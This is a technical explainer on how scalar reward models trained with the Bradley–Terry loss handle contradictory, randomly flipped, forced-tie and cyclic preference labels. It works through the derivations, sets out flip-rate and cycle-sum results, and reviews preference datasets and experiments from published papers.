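# What scalar reward models learn from cyclic and contradictory preference labels

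## How pairwise labels become a reward score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the response's score. It is now almost always a neural network built on a language model. Developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many of these choices, fit the reward model to them, and then train a second language model, the policy, to produce responses that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The annotators' choices reach the policy only as one score per response, but those choices sometimes conflict. Annotators may label the same pair both ways, or they may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The scores in these cases depend on how the reward model is fitted.

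### The dataset

A record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA built a dataset of about 40,000 such records. The team took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and generated the two responses to each prompt with different models from a set of 17. Three to five annotators then independently rated each pair on a six-step scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero.

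The team then kept the three annotations closest to one another, discarded the pair if even those differed by more than two points, and averaged and rounded the rest. Pairs that rounded to zero counted as ties and were left out of reward-model training. If three annotations within two points of one another favor different responses, they can only be ones and minus ones, so their average rounds to zero. In every pair used for training, the three annotations kept therefore favor the same response. The released files include NVIDIA's record of up to three individual judgments per pair, but the usual training recipe doesn't use them. It also ignores the strength of the preference. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, almost everyone reduces the graded scale to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting.

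### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The standard way to turn these labels into scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference r_A − r_B is the reward margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that an annotator prefers A, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 2 means 88%. The margin equals the log-odds of the preference, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that A wins to the probability that B wins.

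*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about annotators that leads to this formula. It assumes that each response has one fixed true value, and that each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias added and picks the response that looks better. If the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. Under these assumptions, annotators can differ only in how their perceptions vary around a value they all share.

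To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the model gave low probability to the label the annotator actually chose. For a winner w and a loser l the loss is

−log σ(r_w − r_l).

The loss has derivative −(1 − σ(r_w − r_l)) with respect to r_w and 1 − σ(r_w − r_l) with respect to r_l. Each training step moves the scores against the derivative, so it raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by equal amounts, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the loser winning.

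Suppose the winner currently scores 1.0 and the loser 1.5. The margin is −0.5, the model gives the observed label a probability of 0.378, and the loss is 0.974. The push is 1 − 0.378 = 0.622. With a step size of 1, the winner rises to 1.622 and the loser falls to 0.878. The margin is now 0.745, the probability 0.678 and the loss 0.388. A second step on the same label would push by only 0.322. The push shrinks with each step but never reaches zero, so a single label has no best margin. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and the margin stops growing only when training ends or when a penalty on large scores or updates from other records offset the push.

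If the starting scores had been 101.0 and 101.5, every number in the calculation except the scores would have been the same, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change that difference, and the constant can vary between prompts. So an answer that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

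A real reward model computes all scores from shared weights rather than storing a separate score for each response, so a training step on one pair also changes the scores of similar responses, including responses to other prompts. Sun and colleagues point out that the method is usable only because of this sharing, since there are far too few labels to estimate each response's score separately.

### What the fit recovers

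Scores constrain how preference probabilities relate to each other. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, both score margins are 1, so the margin between A and C must be 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. If annotators prefer A to C only 60% of the time, no scores can match all three figures, even though the responses have an obvious order.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what the fit returns then. Their answer uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another, and is zero only when the two agree. For a pair on which a share p of the labels favours A, while the model predicts q, it is

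p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is provably the same as minimising the average of this quantity over all pairs, weighted by how often the dataset compares each pair.

The average loss over all labels on one pair, in both directions, is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), where p is the observed share of labels favouring one response and q is the model's prediction of that share. This equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on p. The scores can't change that term, so minimising the loss means minimising the divergence. For a single pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is q − p, so training increases the margin when the model's prediction is below the observed share and decreases it when the prediction is above.

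If some set of scores can match every observed preference share, and the network can represent those scores, the best fit matches them all. Otherwise, the fit is a compromise that weights each pair by its number of comparisons, so a pair with a hundred comparisons counts a hundred times as much as a pair with one. These weights depend on which responses someone chose to compare and how often, not on how strongly labelers felt.

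Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on artificial data with 16 items and a small neural network. They made one set of preference probabilities that scores could express, then altered it so that no scores could, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the scores was small in both cases, 0.098 on the original data and 0.073 on the altered data. But the predicted probabilities missed the true ones by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the original data and 6.6 on the altered data. More labels bring the learned scores closer to the best-fitting ones, but even those cannot express the altered preferences. Because the data are artificial, the experiment does not show how far real preferences are from anything scores can express.

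### Four things that pass for "noise"

People tend to file several different problems under noisy or inconsistent labels. Take one prompt with three responses, A, B and C.

Two labels contradict each other when they give different winners for the same pair. Suppose A beats B in one label and B beats A in another, while A and B each beat C in a single label. The order of A and B is then in doubt, but C still ranks below both.

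A majority cycle is a loop of responses in which each beats the next by a majority of labels, and the last beats the first in the same way. For example, if each pair has ten labels, responses A, B and C form a cycle when six labels favour A over B, six favour B over C, and six favour C over A. Here, four labels on each pair contradict the other six, but a cycle can also form without contradictory labels if each pair has only one label and the three labels favour A over B, B over C, and C over A.

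Annotators can disagree even when each has stable preferences. Suppose Ana always ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and Ben always ranks them C, B, A. If both label every pair, the dataset contains contradictory labels for all three pairs. If Ana labels only A against B, and Ben only B against C, the dataset records that A and C both beat B, and the labels don't reveal the disagreement. With three annotators whose rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, every pair splits two to one and the majority preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although each annotator is consistent.

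Random labelling errors can produce a loop even with a single annotator. If an annotator who ranks A above B above C picks the wrong response 10% of the time, independently on each pair, labelling each pair once will produce a loop 9% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips. Repeating the questions eliminates this kind of loop, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement between Ana and Ben.

Contradictory labels and cycles are patterns in the records. Disagreement and error are possible causes, but the cause is hard to infer from the pattern. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to infer it for graphic design, where panels of five professional designers ranked images from four generators. They compared the designers' agreement, the size of the majorities and the presence of majority cycles with what random raters would produce. At least two of the three measures ruled out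 random rating on each of nine criteria. The results could still reflect either a weak shared taste with errors or groups of designers who want different things.

The same difficulty arises with text data. In the MultiPref dataset, two experts and two crowdworkers label every pair. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts on an item gave different labels 50.1% of the time, ties included. On the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This shows that the labels conflict, but not why. Experts and crowdworkers may have different standards, but if all four annotators shared one standard and each independently picked the wrong response about 18% of the time, roughly 9% of such items would show the same reversal (leaving ties aside).

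### One comparison per prompt

MultiPref is unusual in making such conflicts visible. In reward-model training, a response is typically compared with only one other response, and only once. Public chatbot leaderboards compare the same models many times. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports the number of distinct response pairs per prompt in two NVIDIA datasets after removing ties. In HelpSteer2, 6,764 of 6,765 prompts have only one distinct pair. In HelpSteer3, 22,112 of 22,756 do, and exactly one prompt has comparisons that form a closed loop, which may not be a cycle of preferences. The HelpSteer3 training file has 36,299 rows, far more than it has prompts, and most of the surplus appears to be repeated records. By the theorem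 above, each repeat adds weight to its pair but no information.

Labels for several pairs per prompt cannot necessarily form a cycle. The dataset in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) has 5,386 pairs for 2,243 prompts, but 95.8% of the prompts have just one accepted response. All the pairs for such a prompt share the same winner, so they cannot form a cycle even if the annotators' preferences are cyclic. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons for 5,323 prompts, or about two per prompt, but a cycle among three responses requires three. Its four labels per comparison do expose contradictions, but *ResponseRank* (2025) drew one of the four at random for training to imitate typical RLHF data, which removed the contradictions within each pair from the training set.

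Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, includes 2,582 sets of responses that were each judged by at least ten people (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). This is enough to measure disagreement properly, but cycles are harder to find because annotators pick a favourite from four responses. If a developer converts each pick into three pairs, with the favourite beating each of the others, then A beats B in most of the pairs that compare them exactly when more people picked A than B. These counts put the responses in order, so the majority preferences cannot form a cycle.

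Most training sets look free of conflict within a single prompt, but labels on different prompts can conflict. Suppose one annotator prefers the short answer to "explain photosynthesis to a child" and another prefers the long answer to "explain photosynthesis to a ten-year-old". If a network represents the two prompts almost identically, these labels act like contradictory labels on one pair and push the same weights in opposite directions. Labels on three near-identical prompts can form a cycle in the same way: annotators prefer a short answer to a detailed one on the first prompt, a detailed answer to a friendly one on the second, and a friendly answer to a short one on the third.

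Pooling data from sources with different annotators and instructions makes such collisions more likely. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained their reward models on 26 million of them with the Bradley–Terry loss alone. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) pooled six collections and reserved 24,806 pairs for a final check, of which 2,245 had a prompt that also occurred elsewhere in the pool. A repeated prompt doesn't necessarily have conflicting labels, and exact matching misses paraphrases. The audit by Khorasani and colleagues also matched prompts exactly, so it would have treated the two photosynthesis questions as unrelated.

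## Opposite labels on the same pair

Suppose n annotators compare the same two responses to one prompt, and k of them choose A while the other n − k choose B. The fit then has only one quantity to settle, the margin m between A and B. As for any single pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted share σ(m) equals the observed share k/n, which gives

m = log(k / (n − k)).

The formula still holds when A and B appear in other comparisons, as long as no chain of those comparisons links A back to B. The other scores can then shift with the scores of A and B, so the margins in the other comparisons stay the same.

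If two of four labels favour A, the best margin is log 1 = 0, so the two responses get the same score. If three favour A, it is log 3 ≈ 1.10. If all four favour A, there is no best margin, just as with a single label. In that case, gradient descent from equal scores, with steps of size 1 on the average loss, gives a margin of about 3.0 after 10 steps, 5.3 after 100 and 7.6 after 1,000.

The table shows the best margin once developers add a penalty of (λ/2)m² to the total loss over the four labels.

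| Labels for A | No penalty | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| 4 of 4 | unbounded | 4.48 | 2.65 |

A tenfold change in the penalty barely affects the margin when three of four labels agree, because the dissenting label already limits it. When the labels are unanimous, the margin depends mostly on the developer's settings.

The fitted margin can also be far off when a pair has only a few labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) spells out the usual assumption that the preference probability describes a whole population and each annotator's label is one random draw from it. If 90% of the population prefers A, the correct margin is log 9 = 2.20. Four random annotators will all choose A about 66% of the time, which makes the fitted margin unbounded, and will split three to one for A about 29% of the time, which gives log 3 = 1.10. No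 split of four labels on one pair gives 2.20, so a reward model can get near that figure only by pooling many similar pairs.

### Random flips

Some opposite labels are mistakes. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe annotation in two stages. The annotator first picks a response as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and then distraction or tampering flips the label with probability ε. If the true probability of choosing A is p, the share of labels that favour A is

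(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the observed share is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The margin falls from 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, but A still scores higher. Rearranging the formula shows that the observed share minus one half equals (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so when ε is below one half, the observed share stays on the same side of one half as p.

Flipped labels shrink the reward margin most when the true preference is strong. At a 20% flip rate, the margin for a 60% preference falls from 0.41 to 0.24, while the margin for a 99% preference falls from 4.60 to 1.35. No margin can exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 at this flip rate, however strong the true preference.

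Because this shrinkage is uneven, flips can leave data that no scores match, even if scores could match the original data. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, so that under Bradley–Terry A beats C 98.8% of the time. After 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the log-odds for the three pairs are 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. Scores that matched the first two would put A and C 2.09 apart, so they could not also match the third.

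Flips also make the order harder to detect in a finite dataset. They multiply the distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, so establishing the order equally well takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. A 20% flip rate requires about 2.8 times as many, and a 40% rate requires 25 times as many.

The order reverses once more than half the labels on a pair flip. At ε = 0.6, the 90% preference appears as 42%, with a margin of −0.32. Random errors are unlikely to reach that rate across a dataset, but the labels on particular pairs might, such as when most annotators mistake a fluent wrong answer for a correct one. Xu and colleagues therefore give each pair its own ε, which they estimate from the responses' lengths, the responses' probability under the language model, and the current margin.

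Flip rates below one half can still reverse the order of two responses if the rates depend on which response the annotator prefers. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a long answer to a short one, but 30% of them click the wrong button, and 5% of those who prefer the short answer do the same. The long answer then gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44% of the labels and ranks below the short one. Overall, 20% of the labels are flipped. If both groups had flipped 20% of their labels, the long answer would have stayed ahead with 56%.

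Label-flip rates that differ between pairs can do similar damage. Say A beats B 90% of the time and C beats B 80% of the time, with no direct comparison of A and C. If 30% of the labels flip on the first pair and none on the second, A's reward margin over B falls to 0.66 while C's stays at 1.39. The fit then ranks C above A, even though the majority label is still right on both pairs.

### What a network can memorise

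These calculations assume that the fitted probabilities match the observed label shares. A large network may instead memorize individual labels, including mistaken ones, but it can't do so when the dataset contains the same pair with both labels.

The network computes each score from the prompt and the response, so identical copies of a pair always get the same margin m. The loss is −log σ(m) on a copy that favours A and −log σ(−m) on a copy that favours B, and any change that lowers one raises the other. The average loss can't fall below

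−(k/n) log(k/n) − (1 − k/n) log(1 − k/n),

the entropy of the labels. For a two-two split the floor is 0.693, and for three against one it is 0.562. Pushing the margin to 3 in the three-to-one case would nearly eliminate the loss on the three agreeing labels, but the average would rise to 0.80 because of the fourth. More parameters or longer training can't lower the floor. The copies must be identical, though. If one prompt contains a typo that the other lacks, a flexible enough network can learn a different margin for each.

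A wrong label on a pair that occurs only once has no such floor. *Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that when no item appears twice in a dataset and rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the best-fitting rewards are +1 for every chosen item and −1 for every rejected item. The proof doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct, so a wrong label produces the same extreme scores as a correct one. The paper's experiments use simulated robots, but it gives language-model data, with two answers per prompt, as a typical case of data without repeats. The prompt counts for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 support this.

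*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) traces the problem to the usual loss, which trains the model to give the preferred response a 100% chance of winning. A lower target gives a finite margin. Label smoothing, which *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) recommends for reducing overfitting, lowers the target for every pair. A 90% target has the same best margin, 2.20, as nine labels for A and one for B.

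*Command A* (2025) reports that reward models memorise their training data so heavily that performance collapses on a second pass over it. Cohere, the developer of Command A, therefore trains once on about 4 million lower-quality pairs before moving to about 350,000 better ones. Its most reliable pairs get a target of 0.999, which corresponds to a margin of 6.9.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They flipped training labels in three datasets and trained small networks on fixed text features for up to 600 passes, stopping early when progress stalled. Networks trained the ordinary way explained 64% of the variation in clean test labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The best of 15 existing noise-handling methods explained 75%, and their own method explained 77%. They attribute the gap to memorisation,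 but shrunken predictions would also explain less variation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Their models also predict a label for each response on its own, so the result applies to Bradley–Terry training only by analogy.

### Majority voting against keeping every label

If three of five annotators choose A, training on all five labels gives a reward margin of log(3/2) = 0.41, as does training once on a target of 0.6. A majority vote replaces the five labels with a single label for A, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and no finite margin is optimal. The training record is then the same as if all five annotators had chosen A. The vote also cuts the pair's weight in the loss from five labels to one.

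Voting does help if the minority labels are errors. Suppose A is better and each annotator independently prefers it 74% of the time. The majority of five annotators is then right 89% of the time. Across many similar pairs, a reward model would learn a margin of about 2.05 from the votes, compared with 1.05 from the individual labels. Voting would therefore recover most of the margin lost to flipped labels in the earlier example, where the true margin was 2.20.

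Majority voting is misleading when the minority labels reflect real preferences. If 60% of the population prefers A, the majority of a five-person panel favours A 68% of the time, and the learned margin rises from 0.41 to 0.77. The margin grows without limit as panels get larger, although nobody's preference has changed. Before choosing between majority voting and keeping every label, a developer has to decide whether dissenting labels are mistakes, and the counts alone aren't enough to determine that. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which describes majority voting as standard, trained reward models with both methods and found large margins on contested pairs even when every label was kept.

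### Experiments with ambiguous and flipped labels

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, tested the effect of ambiguous preferences on artificial data. Each "prompt" was a list of ten random numbers with two possible responses, whose true rewards followed a known sine formula. They trained a small network on 16,384 comparisons. For 10% to 80% of these, they replaced the true preference probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 before drawing the label. They measured regret, the true reward lost by picking the response that the network scored higher, on an untouched test set. Regret rose and varied more between runs as the share of ambiguous pairs increased.

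The replacement values average one half, so redrawing a share s of the pairs has the same average effect as flipping s/2 of the labels. Even the 80% condition amounts to a 40% flip rate, at which unlimited data would still give the right order. The added regret therefore comes from having too few labels, consistent with the 25-fold increase calculated above. Luo and colleagues also proved an upper bound on regret that depends on how clear the preferences are. If e is the squared error in the learned rewards, the bound grows as e^(1/(3 − 2α)), where α runs from 0, with no guarantee of clarity, to 1, for the clearest preferences. Ignoring constants, e = 0.01 gives a bound of 0.22 at α = 0 and 0.01 at α = 1.

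Results on real text are similar. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. As more labels were flipped, the predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5, as expected from the formula. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, flipping labels also reduced the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086. This is consistent with models becoming overconfident when trained on only one label per pair.

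Shen and colleagues conclude that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped, which understates the losses in their lowest figures. Guessing already gets 50% of pairs right, so if a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean 55% accuracy and the loss of about three-quarters of the model's advantage over guessing.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of flipping them. Since a random label is right about half the time, this does roughly half as much damage as flipping the same share. On RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models score the better answer higher, average accuracy was 84% with clean labels. It fell to 80%, 76% and 72% with 25%, 50% and 75% random labels, and to 53% when all were random. Accuracy also differed widely between kinds of question, since small margins are the first to be lost in sampling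 noise. With 75% random labels, it was still 74% on safety questions but only 55% on difficult chat questions.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports the most detailed flip experiment, which used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of chatbot comparisons. Wu trained two reward models, one built on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one on Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), for one pass over 160,800 pairs with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped. The average margin on test pairs halved at an estimated flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

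A model that fit the labels exactly would lose at least half its margin at a flip rate of 25%, because 1 − 2ε is then one half and strong preferences shrink faster. Flips already in the data don't change this limit, since new flips shrink the remaining margin in the same way. The DeBERTa result agrees with the formula, but the Gemma result doesn't, possibly because Gemma's single training pass ended before its margins on clean data had finished growing. That would make the drop at higher flip rates look smaller.

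At a 10% flip rate, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although the model ordered the two responses differently from the clean model on 11% of test pairs. Some pairs must have gone from wrong to right, offsetting most of those that went from right to wrong. DeBERTa's confident correct predictions fell from 39% of test pairs with clean labels to almost none when half the labels were flipped, while confident wrong predictions didn't increase. This pattern points to shrinkage rather than widespread memorisation of false patterns, which would have produced confident mistakes.

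The effect of flipping labels depended heavily on which pairs were flipped. Wu flipped either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest. Flipping the large-margin pairs left the average margin largely intact, while flipping the small-margin pairs nearly eliminated it. The pair-by-pair formula can't explain this, because the damage spreads to other pairs through the network's shared weights. *Secrets of RLHF* found that flipping the labels on its weakest pairs improved the reward model. This doesn't contradict Wu's result, because the paper identifies those pairs as mislabelled, so flipping them corrected the labels.

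### When annotators cannot declare a tie

Some opposite labels arise because annotators had no preference but had to choose anyway. Early work on reward learning avoided this. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), annotators comparing video clips could call them equal or say that they couldn't compare them, and only the pairs they couldn't compare were removed from the data. Many datasets for language models were collected without either option.

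In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) worked out the effect on the margin. They used a 1967 extension of Bradley–Terry in which A wins outright with probability σ(m − log θ), B wins outright with probability σ(−m − log θ), and the rest are ties. θ is at least 1, and a larger θ means more ties. Two equally good responses tie a third of the time when θ = 2 and two-thirds of the time when θ = 5.

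Liu and colleagues assume that annotators pick at random when they see a tie but must choose, so each response receives its outright wins plus half the ties. With a true margin of 1 and θ = 2, A wins 57.6% of the time, B wins 15.5% and 26.9% are ties. Under forced choice, A gets 71.0% of the labels, and the learned margin is 0.90. With θ = 5, the learned margin is 0.58. The responses always keep their true order, and the learned margin falls short of the true one by at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. Random flips instead cap the learned margin, however large the true margin is.

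Discarding the ties, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3, raises the learned margin. In the same example, only the outright wins remain, and the margin is log(57.6/15.5) = 1.31, or 1.64 with θ = 5. Keeping each tie with a target of 0.5, as Cohere does for its most reliable tied pairs, lowers the margin, just as one label in each direction would.

The assumption of random choice matters more than the formula. When annotators who would have called a tie are forced to choose, their labels may record a slight preference, which is real information, or an irrelevant habit. Wu recounts a 1977 experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. Showing responses in random order turns such a habit into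 an even split. If one model's answers always appeared on the right, the same habit would give them a margin of up to log 4 = 1.39 even if they were no better.

The experimental evidence for a tie option is weaker than the mathematical argument. In a simulation with known rewards, Liu and colleagues found that the standard fit's margins were further from the truth than the tie model's, but only by 0.02 to 0.04 on average. They also tested a correction for missing ties in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. On HH-RLHF, the correction raised a 160-million-parameter model's test accuracy from 53% to 60%. With two other language models as judges, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with the correction won 54% to 56% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO.

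Those gains are hard to attribute to recovered ties alone. The correction changes the size of each margin but never its sign, so it can improve accuracy only through its effect on training across pairs. The smaller model also started barely above chance. Liu and colleagues had no human tie labels to check against. When they used two language models to identify ties among more than 160,000 HH-RLHF pairs, one found 847 and the other 3,553.

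## Preference cycles and the scores fitted to them

Fitted scores can match any split of the labels on a single pair, because the difference between the two scores can take any value. With three responses, the score differences on two pairs determine the third, so the labels can conflict with every possible set of scores. Sometimes the majority preferences form a cycle, and no ranking agrees with all of them. In other cases, a ranking agrees with every majority, but no Bradley–Terry scores reproduce the sizes of the majorities.

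### Majority cycles and cycle sums

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving ties aside, a reward model can score the majority's favourite higher in every pair, whatever the size of the margins, exactly when the preferences contain no majority cycle. In a cycle, each response would have to outscore the next, so the first would have to outscore itself. Without a cycle, one response beats all the others. Ranking that response first, removing it, and repeating with the rest gives an order that agrees with the majority on every pair.

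They also showed that any majority cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C instead, then A, C and D form one.

Bradley–Terry scores have to match the sizes of the majorities too. Write ℓ_AB for the log-odds that A beats B. The cycle sum of the loop A, B, C is

ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC + ℓ_CA,

and scores can match the observed shares exactly only if this sum is zero on every loop. In a majority cycle all the log-odds are positive, so the sum can't be zero. But the sum can also differ from zero without a majority cycle. In the earlier example with shares of 73%, 73% and 60%, the log-odds around the loop are 1, 1 and −0.41, which add up to 1.59, although the ranking A, B, C agrees with all three majorities.

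There are also intermediate conditions, which *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) lists in order of strength. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that excludes majority cycles, requires A to beat C at least 50% of the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least 60%, and strong stochastic transitivity at least 70%. Bradley–Terry requires exactly 77.8%.

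Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the full proof of the cycle-sum condition. If scores match the data, the log-odds around any loop sum to (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + … + (r_Z − r_A), which is zero because every score cancels. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, give one response a score of 0, and score every other response by adding up the log-odds along any chain of comparisons that leads from it to the first. Every chain gives the same total, because if two differed, going out along one and back along the other would make a loop with a nonzero sum. The difference between any two scores then equals the log-odds for that pair. The proof assumes that comparisons connect all the responses and that no pair is unanimous, since a unanimous pair has infinite log-odds.

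If the dataset compares every pair, checking the loops of three is enough to tell whether every loop sums to zero. The sum around A, B, C, D equals the sum around A, B, C plus the sum around A, C, D, because the log-odds between A and C enter once in each direction and cancel. If some pairs are missing, checking loops of three may not be enough. With comparisons only between A and B, B and C, C and D, and D and A, there are no loops of three, but the loop of four can still have a nonzero sum.

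The number of independent cycles is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of responses, plus one. Comparing all 45 pairs of ten responses gives 36 independent cycles, and the sum around each must be zero. A prompt with two responses and one compared pair has no cycles, so it cannot violate this condition. Nearly every prompt in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 has only one compared pair.

### A balanced cycle gives equal scores

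Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by the same share p, and the dataset compares the three pairs equally often. The best-fitting scores for A, B and C are then equal, whatever p is.

Write x, y and z for the margins r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A. They sum to zero, because each score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The average loss is

(f(x) + f(y) + f(z)) / 3, where f(m) = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m).

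The second derivative of f is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is always positive, so f is strictly convex. Since x, y and z sum to zero, their average is zero, and convexity implies that the average of f over them is at least f(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693. The loss reaches this minimum only when x, y and z are equal, so all three must be zero.

The training steps give the same result. If the scores start equal, the labels on A against B push A's score up in proportion to p − ½, and the labels on C against A push it down by the same amount. The pushes on B and C also cancel, so no score moves.

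If p is 75%, all the margins are 0 and the loss is 0.693. A model that could predict each pair separately would predict 75% for each and reach a loss of 0.562, the lowest possible for labels that split three to one. The fitted scores are the same for a strong cycle as for complete indifference, where every pair splits evenly.

Unanimous labels on a single pair push the margin up without limit, but in a unanimous cycle the margins stay at 0 and the loss stays at 0.693. A model that treated each pair separately could bring that loss arbitrarily close to zero. One label per pair is enough to produce this result. A larger network doesn't help, because it still gives each response to a prompt one score, and the proof holds for any three scores. The proof also extends to longer loops if the shares and the numbers of comparisons are equal all the way round. If they differ, the scores usually differ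 too.

### Splitting the log-odds in two

Most real loops would fall between a balanced cycle and data that scores fit perfectly. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, showed how to split any set of pairwise preferences into a part that scores can express and a remainder that they can't. Their method, the combinatorial Hodge decomposition, works with several measures of preference, including log-odds. For log-odds, the remainder is the cyclic component.

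Suppose the log-odds are 1.5 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.5 for C over A, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. A is then preferred to B in 82% of comparisons, B to C in 73% and C to A in 62%, which makes this a majority cycle. The log-odds sum to 3.0 around the cycle, so dividing the sum equally among the three pairs gives each a cyclic component of 1.0. Subtracting this component leaves 0.5, 0 and −0.5. These sum to zero, so scores can represent them, with B and C tied and A 0.5 above both.

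When the dataset compares every pair equally often, you can get the same scores more quickly by adding up each response's log-odds against the others and dividing by the number of responses. A gets (1.5 − 0.5)/3 = 0.33, B gets (−1.5 + 1.0)/3 = −0.17, and C gets (−1.0 + 0.5)/3 = −0.17.

No other scores come closer to the observed log-odds in squared distance. The part explained by the scores and the cyclic component are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total for the observed log-odds. Here that total is 3.5, of which the scores account for 0.5 and the cyclic component for 3.0, or 86%. Jiang and colleagues propose reporting the size of the remainder alongside any ranking, as a "certificate of reliability".

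The Bradley–Terry fit minimises log loss instead of squared distance, so its margins differ slightly, at about 0.38, 0.03 and −0.41. The decomposition lowers each log-odds by the same amount, 1.0, whereas the fit lowers each probability by the same amount. The fit turns the shares of 82%, 73% and 62% into predictions of 59%, 51% and 40%, each about 22 points lower. The drops must be equal because the gradients on each response's score cancel only if the prediction errors on its two pairs are equal. Okahara and colleagues point out that, for win–loss data, even a balanced set of comparisons doesn't guarantee that the fit recovers the score part exactly. Xing proved that the difference between the fit and the decomposition shrinks with the cube of the largest log-odds, so the two converge as preferences weaken.

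Preferences can have a cyclic component without forming a majority cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, worked out the thresholds for three items with evenly spaced scores. If neighbouring scores are α apart and the cyclic component is β, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and A beating C are α + β, α + β and 2α − β. A majority cycle appears only when β is more than twice α. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, all three log-odds are 1.5, so A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 82% of the time. Scores can't reproduce these figures, because under Bradley–Terry the first two would require A to beat C 95% of the time.

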